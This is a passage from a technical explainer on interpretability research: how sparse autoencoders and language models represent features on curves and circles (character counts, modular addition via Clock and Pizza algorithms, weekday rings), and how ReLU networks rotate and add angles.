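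Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up more and more of the latents, and the share left for new features shrinks towards zero. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

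A circle has a β of 2 by the error formula above, so it should rarely cause problems. Higher-dimensional surfaces are harder to cover. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05 for hyperspheres of dimension 6 to 8.

The value of α in real networks is unclear. They infer 0.5 to 0.7 from how the frequencies of latents fall with rank in SAEs for Gemma. But the slopes they report are −0.57 and −0.74. By their own definition, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They also estimate 0.07 to 0.34 from how fast language models improve with size, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

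Their best evidence against the problem is that tiling stopped when the data varied in length as well as angle. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. This may be because, as with the eight detectors, a narrow detector with a fixed threshold covers a wider arc when the vector is longer, whereas two opposed latents on each axis reconstruct vectors of any length.

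Close neighbours would also suggest fine tiling. With 24 latents evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1) of 0.966. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they inspected, those neighbours never switched on in over 250 million tokens. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for InceptionV1, though some may have been duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling crowds out rare features in practice.

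### Counting characters

The clearest example in a language model involves a position along a line of text instead of an angle. Some documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model predicting the next token must determine whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives only tokens, so it must compute how many characters the line already contains.

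Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's representation of this count is more complicated than a single direction, although a linear readout of the residual stream after an early layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained on several layers together, with 10 million features. Ten of these respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen for larger counts. At most counts, two features are active, as with the eight detectors.

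The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The strengths of the active features determine where an activation lies between those directions.

To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a line with 42 characters and replaced the part of the activation that represents the count with the average for a different count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

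### Why ripples and interference are the same thing

This curve twists through six dimensions, although a smooth arc would be enough to put 150 counts in order. Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise between separating the counts and using few dimensions. The counts would be easy to tell apart if each had a direction similar to those of its close neighbours and orthogonal to the rest, but that would need about as many dimensions as there are counts, and the model uses far fewer.

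We can see the effect of the compromise on a circle, which has no ends to complicate the calculation. The ideal similarity between two directions is then a narrow peak around an angle of zero. A very narrow peak is a sum of waves of every frequency in nearly equal amounts. Keeping only the constant and the waves with one and two cycles leaves five dimensions, and the direction for angle θ is

w(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)/√5

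Two directions an angle δ apart have the dot product

s(δ) = (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ)/5

| Angle apart | Dot product | Distance between the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 1.41 |
| 104° | −0.25 | 1.58 |
| 144° | 0 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0.2 | 1.26 |

The distances show a ripple, in which the curve moves away from its starting point up to about 104° and then comes part of the way back. The dot products show interference if we treat w(0°) and w(180°) as the directions of two features. When the second feature is active with value 1, the readout for the first is 0.2 even though the first is absent.

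The two columns contain the same information, because the squared distance between two points at distance 1 from the origin is 2 − 2s, where s is their dot product. Saying that the curve comes back towards itself and saying that features interfere at long range are therefore two ways of describing the same dot products. A threshold of 0.2 would remove the positive interference in this example and leave the detector on within 60° of its preferred angle.

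Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call *ringing*, in the average activations, in the features' directions and in classifiers trained to recognise each count. They also saw it when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to the six on either side of it and repelled by all the others. The two-cycle wave that bends the circle of months into a saddle is also a ripple of this kind, but its amplitudes come from how often the months occur together.

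### When a curve represents a feature

These examples treat a point on the curve as a value of the feature. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes this precise by defining a feature as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. An on-or-off feature is a set with one value.

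Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that this direction changes continuously with the value. If so, the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the values, so a circle of values gives a closed loop, which may be bent.

They then assume that the cosine similarity between the directions for two nearby values is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. If the directions have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2g(d²), which is close to −2g′(0)d² when d is small. A short step d in the feature therefore becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0)) × d on the curve. These steps add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature.

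For a plain circle, this factor is 1. For the rippled circle in five dimensions, it is √2, so nearby angles are about 1.41 times as far apart as on the plain circle, although every point is still at distance 1 from the origin. The ripples therefore make nearby values easier to distinguish. Modell and colleagues add that extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions of the value with a linear readout, an advantage the eight detectors also had.

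They tested the theory on dates and colours in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker.

The years came out in almost perfect order, but the gaps between recent years were too large. When Modell and colleagues measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the result describes the curve well but tests the theory only weakly. For the text vectors, they also had to discard all but the first few principal components, though the others often had clear structure. The evidence that values form a curve in the right order is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular distance.

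### Many features or one curve

Modell and colleagues conjecture that the dictionary vectors of an SAE trace the curve, and the ten character-count features do trace it. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. We can work out the position on the curve from the strengths of the ten features, and vice versa, apart from a small reconstruction error.

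We can also describe the computations that use the count in terms of either curves or features. The model represents the line's width on a similar curve. An attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, compares the two by sliding the count curve along itself so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then large when the line is nearly full. The feature description of this step lists the weights between every count feature and every width feature. Both descriptions are correct, but the list is much longer, and Gurnee and colleagues call the difference a *complexity tax*.

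On a circle, the latents are also partly arbitrary. Turning all eight detectors by 10° gives another set that covers the circle equally well, so two SAEs trained on the same activations could learn different latents for the same curve. A line of text has a beginning, which may fix where the tiling starts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is why dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges for the character count. This similarity is also evidence against the concern, raised by Michaud and colleagues, that larger dictionaries would tile the curve more and more finely.

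The two descriptions lead to different ways of steering. If h is at 10° and we switch on the detector for 90° while leaving the others alone, we get a combination of detector activations that no angle produces. Moving h along the circle changes all the detectors together, so the combination always matches some angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives this as one reason why steering with single latents often works poorly.

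Describing the activations as one curve implies that every point along it has a meaning for later layers, whereas describing them as many separate features leaves open the possibility that the network only ever uses a few of the points. The two descriptions conflict when they differ about the points in between. Finding out which is correct requires experiments on how later layers respond, because the arrangement of the activations isn't enough evidence by itself.

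In practice, SAEs often represent a curve with many overlapping latents, rather than a short list of features or a neat tiling. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined five SAE designs on one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A compact representation would need about as many latents as the curve has dimensions, but the reconstructions kept improving as latents were added well beyond that number, because many latents shared each curve. On the curve for calendar years, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

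To recover a curve from an SAE, one therefore has to find which latents belong together. In a test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the latents' directions were little help for grouping them, since latents on distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Statistics on which latents are active together separated the three groups much better. The same method also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

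## Rotating and adding angles with ReLU units

When Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a character count with a line width, an attention head slides one curve along itself. On a circle, sliding every point by the same angle θ is a rotation, which moves (x₁, x₂) to

y₁ = x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ

y₂ = x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

Rotation by a fixed angle θ is linear, so a ReLU layer can perform it exactly. Two units are enough if no coordinate y falls below −1, because ReLU(y + 1) − 1 then equals y. Both units stay on, so all the points lie in one activation region. Four units can rotate any point, because ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) equals y everywhere. Different units are on for different points, which gives four activation regions. There is still only one linear region, because the layer computes the same rotation on all four.

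A network without ReLUs could do this just as well. The boundaries are useful when the network should rotate a point for some inputs but not others.

### A rotation with a switch

Let a be an *on-indicator*, a number that is 1 if the rotation should happen and 0 if the output should be zero. For each rotated coordinate y, the circuit computes

ReLU(y + 2a − 1) − a

If a is 1, this is ReLU(y + 1) − 1, which equals y. If a is 0, it is ReLU(y − 1), which is zero. Both hold for y between −1 and 1.

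For example, a 90° turn takes (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6). With a = 1, the two units output 1 and 1.6, and subtracting 1 from each gives (0, 0.6). With a = 0, their weighted sums are −1 and −0.4, so both units are off and the result is (0, 0).

The layer's input space has three dimensions, x₁, x₂ and a. Changing a from 0 to 1 moves the input across the boundaries of both units, from a region where the output is zero to one where the layer rotates the point (x₁, x₂). The circuit in effect multiplies the rotated point by a, which no linear map can do, but this works only when a is 0 or 1. While the units are on, the output is y + a − 1, so an indicator of 0.9 lowers both coordinates by 0.1 instead of multiplying them by 0.9.

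The indicator therefore has to stay close to 0 or 1 from layer to layer. Two more units clean it:

new a = ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5)

This is 0 when a ≤ 0.25 and 1 when a ≥ 0.75, with a slope of 2 in between. A single unit, ReLU(2a − 1), also maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it doubles small errors in an indicator that should be 1. Applied repeatedly to 0.95, it gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.

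### Many rotations in one network

A conditional rotation circuit needs four units per layer, two for the point and two for the indicator. To test how many of these circuits can share a network, their designers set the weights by hand so that layers of 1,000 units held 557 circuits, each with its own random angle. Without sharing units, the circuits would have needed 2,228 units per layer.

They spread each circuit unit over six network units and recovered its value by averaging the six. About 13 circuits used each network unit, but for a given circuit unit, any two circuits had at most one of their six network units in common. The network had six layers including the input, so an active circuit rotated its point five times.

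The points had length 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The average circuit did better than this for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. All 557 circuits did better for two rotations when one was active, but for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit did no better than guessing zero on the first rotation.

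The errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. If noise never switched on a unit that should be off, the mean squared error with one active circuit would rise by a fixed amount per layer and reach only about 0.03 after five rotations. In the test, the circuits were no better than guessing by then.

The problem starts with the indicators of inactive circuits. If an inactive circuit shares units with one active circuit, its indicator can be 1/6, which the cleaning step removes. If it shares different units with two active circuits, its indicator can be 1/3, which is above the limit of 0.25. The inactive circuit then begins to switch on, and its units pass noise to other circuits, which may switch on in turn. Even with one active circuit, small errors from many circuits can eventually add up and have the same effect.

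A network could use extra layers to correct the indicators, because each one should be 0 or 1. It could not correct the rotated points this way unless it allowed only certain angles, because every point on the circle is a valid value.

### Why computing costs more than storing

The number of nearly orthogonal feature directions grows exponentially with a layer's width D, but the number of independent circuits grows much more slowly. A circuit with d units per layer has about d² weights per layer, and the network has D², so we can't expect to fit more than about D²/d² circuits. The theory behind the rotation test comes within logarithmic factors of this limit for very wide networks with few active circuits. For the test network, D²/d² is 62,500, but in practice it was already difficult to fit about 2D/d circuits, which is 500.

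The other reason is noise from inactive circuits. An inactive stored feature has the value zero and adds nothing to the other readouts. An inactive circuit also has activations of zero, but its weights are still in the network. If an active circuit leaks into it, those weights can turn the leak into noise for the active circuits in the next layer. If every unit let this noise through, it would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where T is the number of circuits. This factor is always above 1 because superposition requires Td to be larger than D, and in the test it would be about 1.5.

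The flat side of the ReLU prevents most of this growth. As long as the noise is too weak to switch on inactive circuits, only the units of active circuits pass it on. The noise added per layer is then about √(zT) × d/D relative to the signal, where z is the number of active circuits. In the test, this is about 0.09 for one active circuit.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) cites a similar gap for the simpler task of computing whether both features in a pair are on. According to the Adler and Shavit result it quotes, computing m such outputs takes on the order of √m neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, while representing m features can take as few as log m.

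Newgas then trained a network on this task instead of setting the weights by hand. It had 100 on-or-off inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units to compute an output for each of the 4,950 pairs. Every unit contributed to every output, whereas each circuit in the rotation network uses only 24 of the 1,000 units. Within each unit, every input weight took one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups according to their weights for those two inputs, and a linear readout combines the groups to give an output near 1 only if both inputs are on.

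This doesn't show that trained networks would avoid sparse circuits in general. The experiment's inputs were not in superposition, and with only one ReLU layer, noise could not build up across layers. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind the rotation test found that adding noise to the inputs of small networks led to sparse connections.

### Adding two angles

In the conditional rotation, the angle is fixed in the weights. If it is an input instead, turning a point at angle u by an angle v amounts to adding the two angles. The exact formula is

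cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

which multiplies one input by another. A ReLU layer is piecewise linear and can't compute such products exactly.

Small ReLU networks can learn a close approximation to adding angles. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed a one-layer ReLU transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples first and only much later learns to answer new ones correctly. The network represented each number x by the cosine and sine of the angle 360° × kx/113, for five values of the frequency k. Adding two numbers modulo 113 then corresponds to adding their angles, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle by a whole number of full turns.

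The cosine and sine of the summed angle could be read linearly from the 512 ReLU units. A single wave, as a function of the sum, accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in each readout. To choose an answer, the network scored every candidate c by how closely its angle matched the summed angle. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used these frequencies by removing them, but they did not explain how the ReLU units produced the cosine of a sum.

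### How the ReLUs double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an explanation for networks whose attention is constant, so that the two numbers' vectors are simply added before they reach the ReLU layer. Suppose each unit has a phase φ and receives cos(u + φ) + cos(v + φ). A standard identity turns this into

2 cos((u − v)/2) × cos((u + v)/2 + φ)

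The first factor is the same for every unit. If it is positive, the units with phases within 90° of −(u + v)/2 are on, and if it is negative, the opposite half are on. In both cases, the position of the active half encodes the sum. Doubling the phases removes the ambiguity between the two halves, because the half turn between them becomes a full turn. The doubled phase at the middle of the active half is therefore always −(u + v).

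The next layer can double the phases by giving each unit the output weight cos 2φ. If there are many units with evenly spread phases, the sum over them becomes an integral. Writing t for (u + v)/2 + φ and leaving out the first factor, we get

∫ ReLU(cos t) cos 2φ dφ = cos(u + v) × ∫ cos t cos 2t dt = (2/3) cos(u + v)

where the second integral runs from −90° to 90°, the range where the ReLU is on. Restoring the first factor gives

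(4/3) |cos((u − v)/2)| cos(u + v)

The absolute value appears because a negative factor activates the opposite half of the units, which has the same output weights. Output weights of −sin 2φ give the sine of the sum in the same way.

A few units are enough to see how the linear regions do this. Take eight units with phases 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. Together they receive the vector

m = (cos u + cos v, sin u + sin v)

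which points halfway between the two angles, or directly away from that. The units have no biases, so their boundaries cut the plane of m into eight wedges of 45°. In the wedge from 0° to 45°, the cosine and sine readouts are

(m₁ − m₂, 1.41 m₂)

This linear map sends the edge at 0° to 0° and the edge at 45° to 90°, so it doubles the wedge's angle. The other wedges have similar maps, so as m goes once around the plane, the output goes around twice.

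For u = 50° and v = 10°, m is (1.63, 0.94), which points to 30°. The output is (0.69, 1.33), which points to 62.6°, while the true sum is 60°. With eight units the direction is never more than 3.2° off, and more units make the wedges narrower and the error smaller. The doubling comes from using a different linear map in each wedge, though none of these maps doubles angles exactly throughout its wedge.

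Yip and colleagues checked the explanation on a network that adds modulo 59. The output phases of its units were almost exactly twice their input phases, and the sums over the actual units differed from the integrals by 3% to 5%. They then trained 150 more networks. The explanation fits many of these networks, but not all of them equally well. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from units dominated by a constant term. The output phases were close to twice the input phases at every main frequency in 78 of those 100, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases.

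### The blind spot

The factor |cos((u − v)/2)| is zero when the two angles are opposite. Their vectors then cancel, so m is zero whatever the sum is. For example, 0° and 180° add up to 180°, while 90° and 270° add up to 360°, which is equivalent to 0°, but both pairs give m = 0. The information is lost before it reaches the ReLUs, so adding more units doesn't help.

Two numbers modulo 59 are never exactly opposite on the circle, because 59 is odd, but some pairs come close. At frequency 1, the numbers 0 and 29 are 177° apart, and the factor is only 0.03. At frequency 2, they are 354° apart, which is almost a full turn, and the factor is nearly 1. A network that uses several frequencies can therefore rely on one frequency for pairs where another's factor is small.

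The network also needs several frequencies to separate neighbouring answers. At frequency 1, the scores for the correct answer and the next number are proportional to 1 and 0.994. Adding the scores for other frequencies lowers the total for wrong answers, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues discovered this method and its weakness in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), before Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU step. They called it the Pizza algorithm because m lies in the same two opposite slices of a disc for all pairs with the same sum. They called the method that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock algorithm. In that method, signal strength does not depend on u − v.

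"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs. With only one circle of the constant-attention network's number vectors kept, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. This reduced network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at the differences between inputs where the Pizza formula predicts a blind spot. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, although a footnote gives 99.7%.

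The three circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For every pair of numbers, at least one circle gives a factor of 0.43 or more, so no pair is close to the blind spot of all three. But some pairs have small factors in two circles and depend mostly on the third.

### Doubled frequencies

The constant-attention network also had three fainter circles at twice the main frequencies. If v is u + 180°, the doubled vectors for u and v both point in the direction 2u. The sum u + v is 2u + 180°, which is the opposite direction, so negating the doubled vectors gives the right answer in the blind spot without any ReLU. With all six circles, the network answered every pair correctly. Zhong and colleagues thought the extra circles played only a small part in the predictions.

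Yip and colleagues found that a unit's weaker frequencies also affect the scores. In about 84% of the units across their good networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one. In their main network, the Clock formula fitted the complete scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network couldn't multiply through attention.

We can see the effect by splitting the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute value doubles the angle. The x/2 part of the main wave cancels when we sum over all phases, but it passes on the doubled frequency. If the second wave has relative strength β and the opposite sign, it adds

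−πβ cos(u − v) cos(u + v)

In the blind spot, cos(u − v) is −1, so this supports the correct answer. When u and v are equal, it reduces a signal that is already strong. With β = 0.21, the coefficient of cos(u + v) ranges from about 0.67 to 1, instead of 0 to 1.33. The scores then depend much less on the difference between the numbers and look like those of a Clock network.

When Yip and colleagues counted only the contribution of the absolute value, the Pizza formula again fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. A close fit between the Clock formula and a network's scores therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies its inputs.

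### Separate phases for the two numbers

The blind spot also disappears if each unit can apply a different phase to each number. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers units that receive cos(u + φ₁) + cos(v + φ₂), with independent random phases, and gives them output phases of φ₁ + φ₂. The factor for one unit is then

|cos((u − v + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|

so each value of φ₁ − φ₂ puts the blind spot at a different distance between the angles. Averaged over all units, the factor is a constant, 2/π, and the output is proportional to cos(u + v) with no dependence on the difference. This requires the units to have separate weights for the two numbers, which a network that adds the vectors beforehand doesn't have. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a two-layer ReLU network for sums of any fixed number of terms, with weights that resemble those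 of the Pizza algorithm.

### What training finds

Whether a network learns these constructions in training depends on the network. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength, perhaps because a wider ReLU layer can do more of the computation. Many of their networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Among the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer had clearly circular number vectors, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

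*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner result in simpler networks, which had 512 ReLU units and no attention and were trained on addition modulo 23. After training, each unit used a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 available frequencies. The output phases were twice the input phases, and the phases at each frequency were almost evenly spread, as the integral requires. The even spread matters because each unit alone gives a poor signal, and the errors cancel only when the units' outputs are added.

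He and colleagues attribute the single frequencies to competition between frequencies within each unit. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its output phase starts close to twice its input phase, and the frequency with the best combination of starting strength and phase eventually dominates. Their detailed proofs are mainly for units that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one ReLU unit need not settle on a single frequency.

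Researchers also disagree about how different the Clock and Pizza algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises the original distinction as adding angles versus adding vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, the scores from units with frequency 15 peak about every four numbers, since 59/15 is 3.93. These units narrow the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and units with other frequencies rule out most of those that remain.

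## Whether the weekday circle in language models is continuous

The networks that add modulo 59 or 113 place their numbers on circles but use only 59 or 113 points on each circle. The sum of two numbers is always at one of these points, so the positions between them need not represent anything.

Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle. A plot of seven points in calendar order can suggest three separate claims. The *arrangement* claim is that the activations for the days lie in that order around a closed curve. The *continuity* claim is that points between the days also have meaning, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday night. The *rotation* claim is that the model computes which day comes three days after Friday by moving around the circle. The arrangement claim implies neither of the others, and the modular addition networks show that a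 model can compute on a circle without continuity.

### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for such shapes. Neighbouring latents that tile a circle have similar dictionary vectors, so the researchers clustered similar vectors, rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters, looked at roughly half of the clusters, and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days and the months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

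A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do two unrelated features plotted together. To tell these cases apart, Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places. Real data never fits these conditions exactly, so they use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. For the weekday cluster in GPT-2, they measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 47.5%. The cluster ranked ninth best out of 1,000 on a score combining both indices.

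These scores do not test continuity. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon have a separability index of 1.95 bits, well above the measured value, even though there are no points between them. Engels and colleagues note that their plots show nothing between adjacent days.

### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

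The intervention substitutes a new day for the one in the question by changing the activation's position on the circle. First, a linear map fitted to the five leading principal components finds the plane in which the seven days lie closest to evenly spaced points on a circle. The intervention then sets the activation's position in this plane to the new day's point and replaces the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (its score before the softmax) was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's. The average difference was 2.01 when the intervention used the plane from the SAE cluster instead. The effect disappeared after about layer 17, because by then the model had copied the day to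 the last token of the prompt.

The circle is therefore enough to specify which day the question is about. The intervention doesn't show how the model computes the answer from that day, and because it uses only the seven points, it doesn't settle whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues also tried other positions in the plane, at 100 angles and distances up to twice the circle's radius, and found that the model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only which answer had the highest logit, and a map of seven possible answers has sharp borders whether the model's response changes gradually or suddenly.

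In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which has been offered as evidence that the circle is continuous. "Weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday, although it means both days together rather than a time between them, and "winter" lay between December and January. Co-occurrence could explain the positions of these two words, since a word that appears with both neighbours should have a direction between theirs.

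### Steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied the arcs directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve (a spline) through the seven averages. They also took the model's average output distribution for each answer, replaced each probability with its square root so that ordinary distance would be a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ, and fitted a second curve through the seven results.

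For weekdays, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. The difference was larger for months, where the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line through the inside of the circle. On the curved path, probability moved steadily from each day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call teleportation. By their measure, the outputs strayed from the output curve by 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one.

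They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths bent in the same way as the activation curve, which accounted for their shape with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. These experiments are good evidence that the curve is a better path for steering than a straight line.

They are weaker evidence for continuity. Both curves are interpolations through seven averages, so neither shows that the model produces activations between the days on its own. Smooth change is also expected close to the output. Suppose the logit for each day is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the activation and that day's direction, and the days are evenly spaced around the circle. Monday's probability is then 96% at Monday's direction, 87% a quarter of the way to Tuesday, and 50% halfway. This change is smooth because the cosine and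 softmax functions are smooth, even if the model never produces an activation between two days.

### Seven spokes

If the continuity claim holds, steering should also have a gradual effect when many layers still have to process the activation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, Not a Ring*, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated for all seven days. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a spline through the average activations for the seven days, forming a ring. To steer a prompt about Monday to a point on this ring, they subtracted Monday's average from that point and added the result to the activation at the word "Monday".

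They did most of their steering at layer 2. As they moved around the ring in equal steps, the output and the late activations changed little near each day and quickly in between, so the response had seven plateaus. The response was much smoother when they steered at layer 28. When they steered at layer 2 and measured the response from layer 3 to layer 31, the difference between slow and fast stretches grew with depth. Earlier work on activation plateaus found the same dependence on the number of layers.

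They then measured sensitivity at individual points using the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28. The points lay at 56 angles and at distances from the centre of up to 1.6 times the ring's radius. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day. These minima continued inwards and outwards from the ring, forming seven spokes with more sensitive areas between them.

The depth of the minima depends on the direction of the change to the layer-2 activation. The table gives the ratio of the late layer's sensitivity between days to its sensitivity at the days.

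| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| all directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast in sensitivity between the arcs and the days is large only along the ring. With all directions combined, the arcs in Llama are only 12% more sensitive than the days, and in GPT-2 XL there is practically no difference. The seven spokes are therefore clear in two of the three models, and even in those two the sensitivity minima across all directions are shallow.

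The cleaning step in the conditional rotation network suggests why a model might behave this way. If only seven angles are valid, later layers can push an activation back towards the nearest one, as that network did with its indicators. Such a step is flat near the valid angles and steep between them. Repeating it makes the steep parts steeper, so a slope of 2 after one step becomes 4 after two and 8 after three. A similar correction in a language model would explain why the staircase sharpens with depth, though Gupta and colleagues did not test for this mechanism.

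### The day in the question and the day in the answer

The disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues comes partly from what each experiment steers. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the weekday arithmetic questions, where two positions are relevant: the word "Monday", which holds the day in the question, and the last token, which holds the answer once the model has computed it. Steering at "Monday" produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never from layer 22 on. Steering at the last token never produced it before layer 18, but did so 83% of the time by layer 31.

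Steering "Monday" at layer 2 again produced a staircase, with the output 3.56 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between days as at them. Steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth response. Both results can be correct, because the staircase comes from steering a day in the model's input and the smooth response from steering the answer it is about to output. But if the ring represented a continuous quantity that the model computes with, we would expect a gradual response at the earlier position as well.

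Gupta and colleagues also considered whether the staircase arises only because the vocabulary contains seven separate weekday names. This was part of the reason they chose sentences such as those about missed trains, after which the seven names together have only 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. Steering still changed the logits of the weekday names a lot. When they removed these names before calculating the output distribution, the response became much weaker but kept its seven peaks. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output directions were no more similar to those of the weekday names than those of random tokens were.

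The choice of curve is harder to rule out as a cause. The spline is only one way to connect seven points, and it may leave the region where natural activations lie. A different path from Monday to Tuesday might give a more even response. Gupta and colleagues reply that this possibility is a reason not to read meaning into a fitted curve. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model naturally produces.

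### What could lie between two days

High sensitivity on the arcs would matter less if ordinary text often produced activations there. Gupta and colleagues looked for them in three ways, starting with the time of day.

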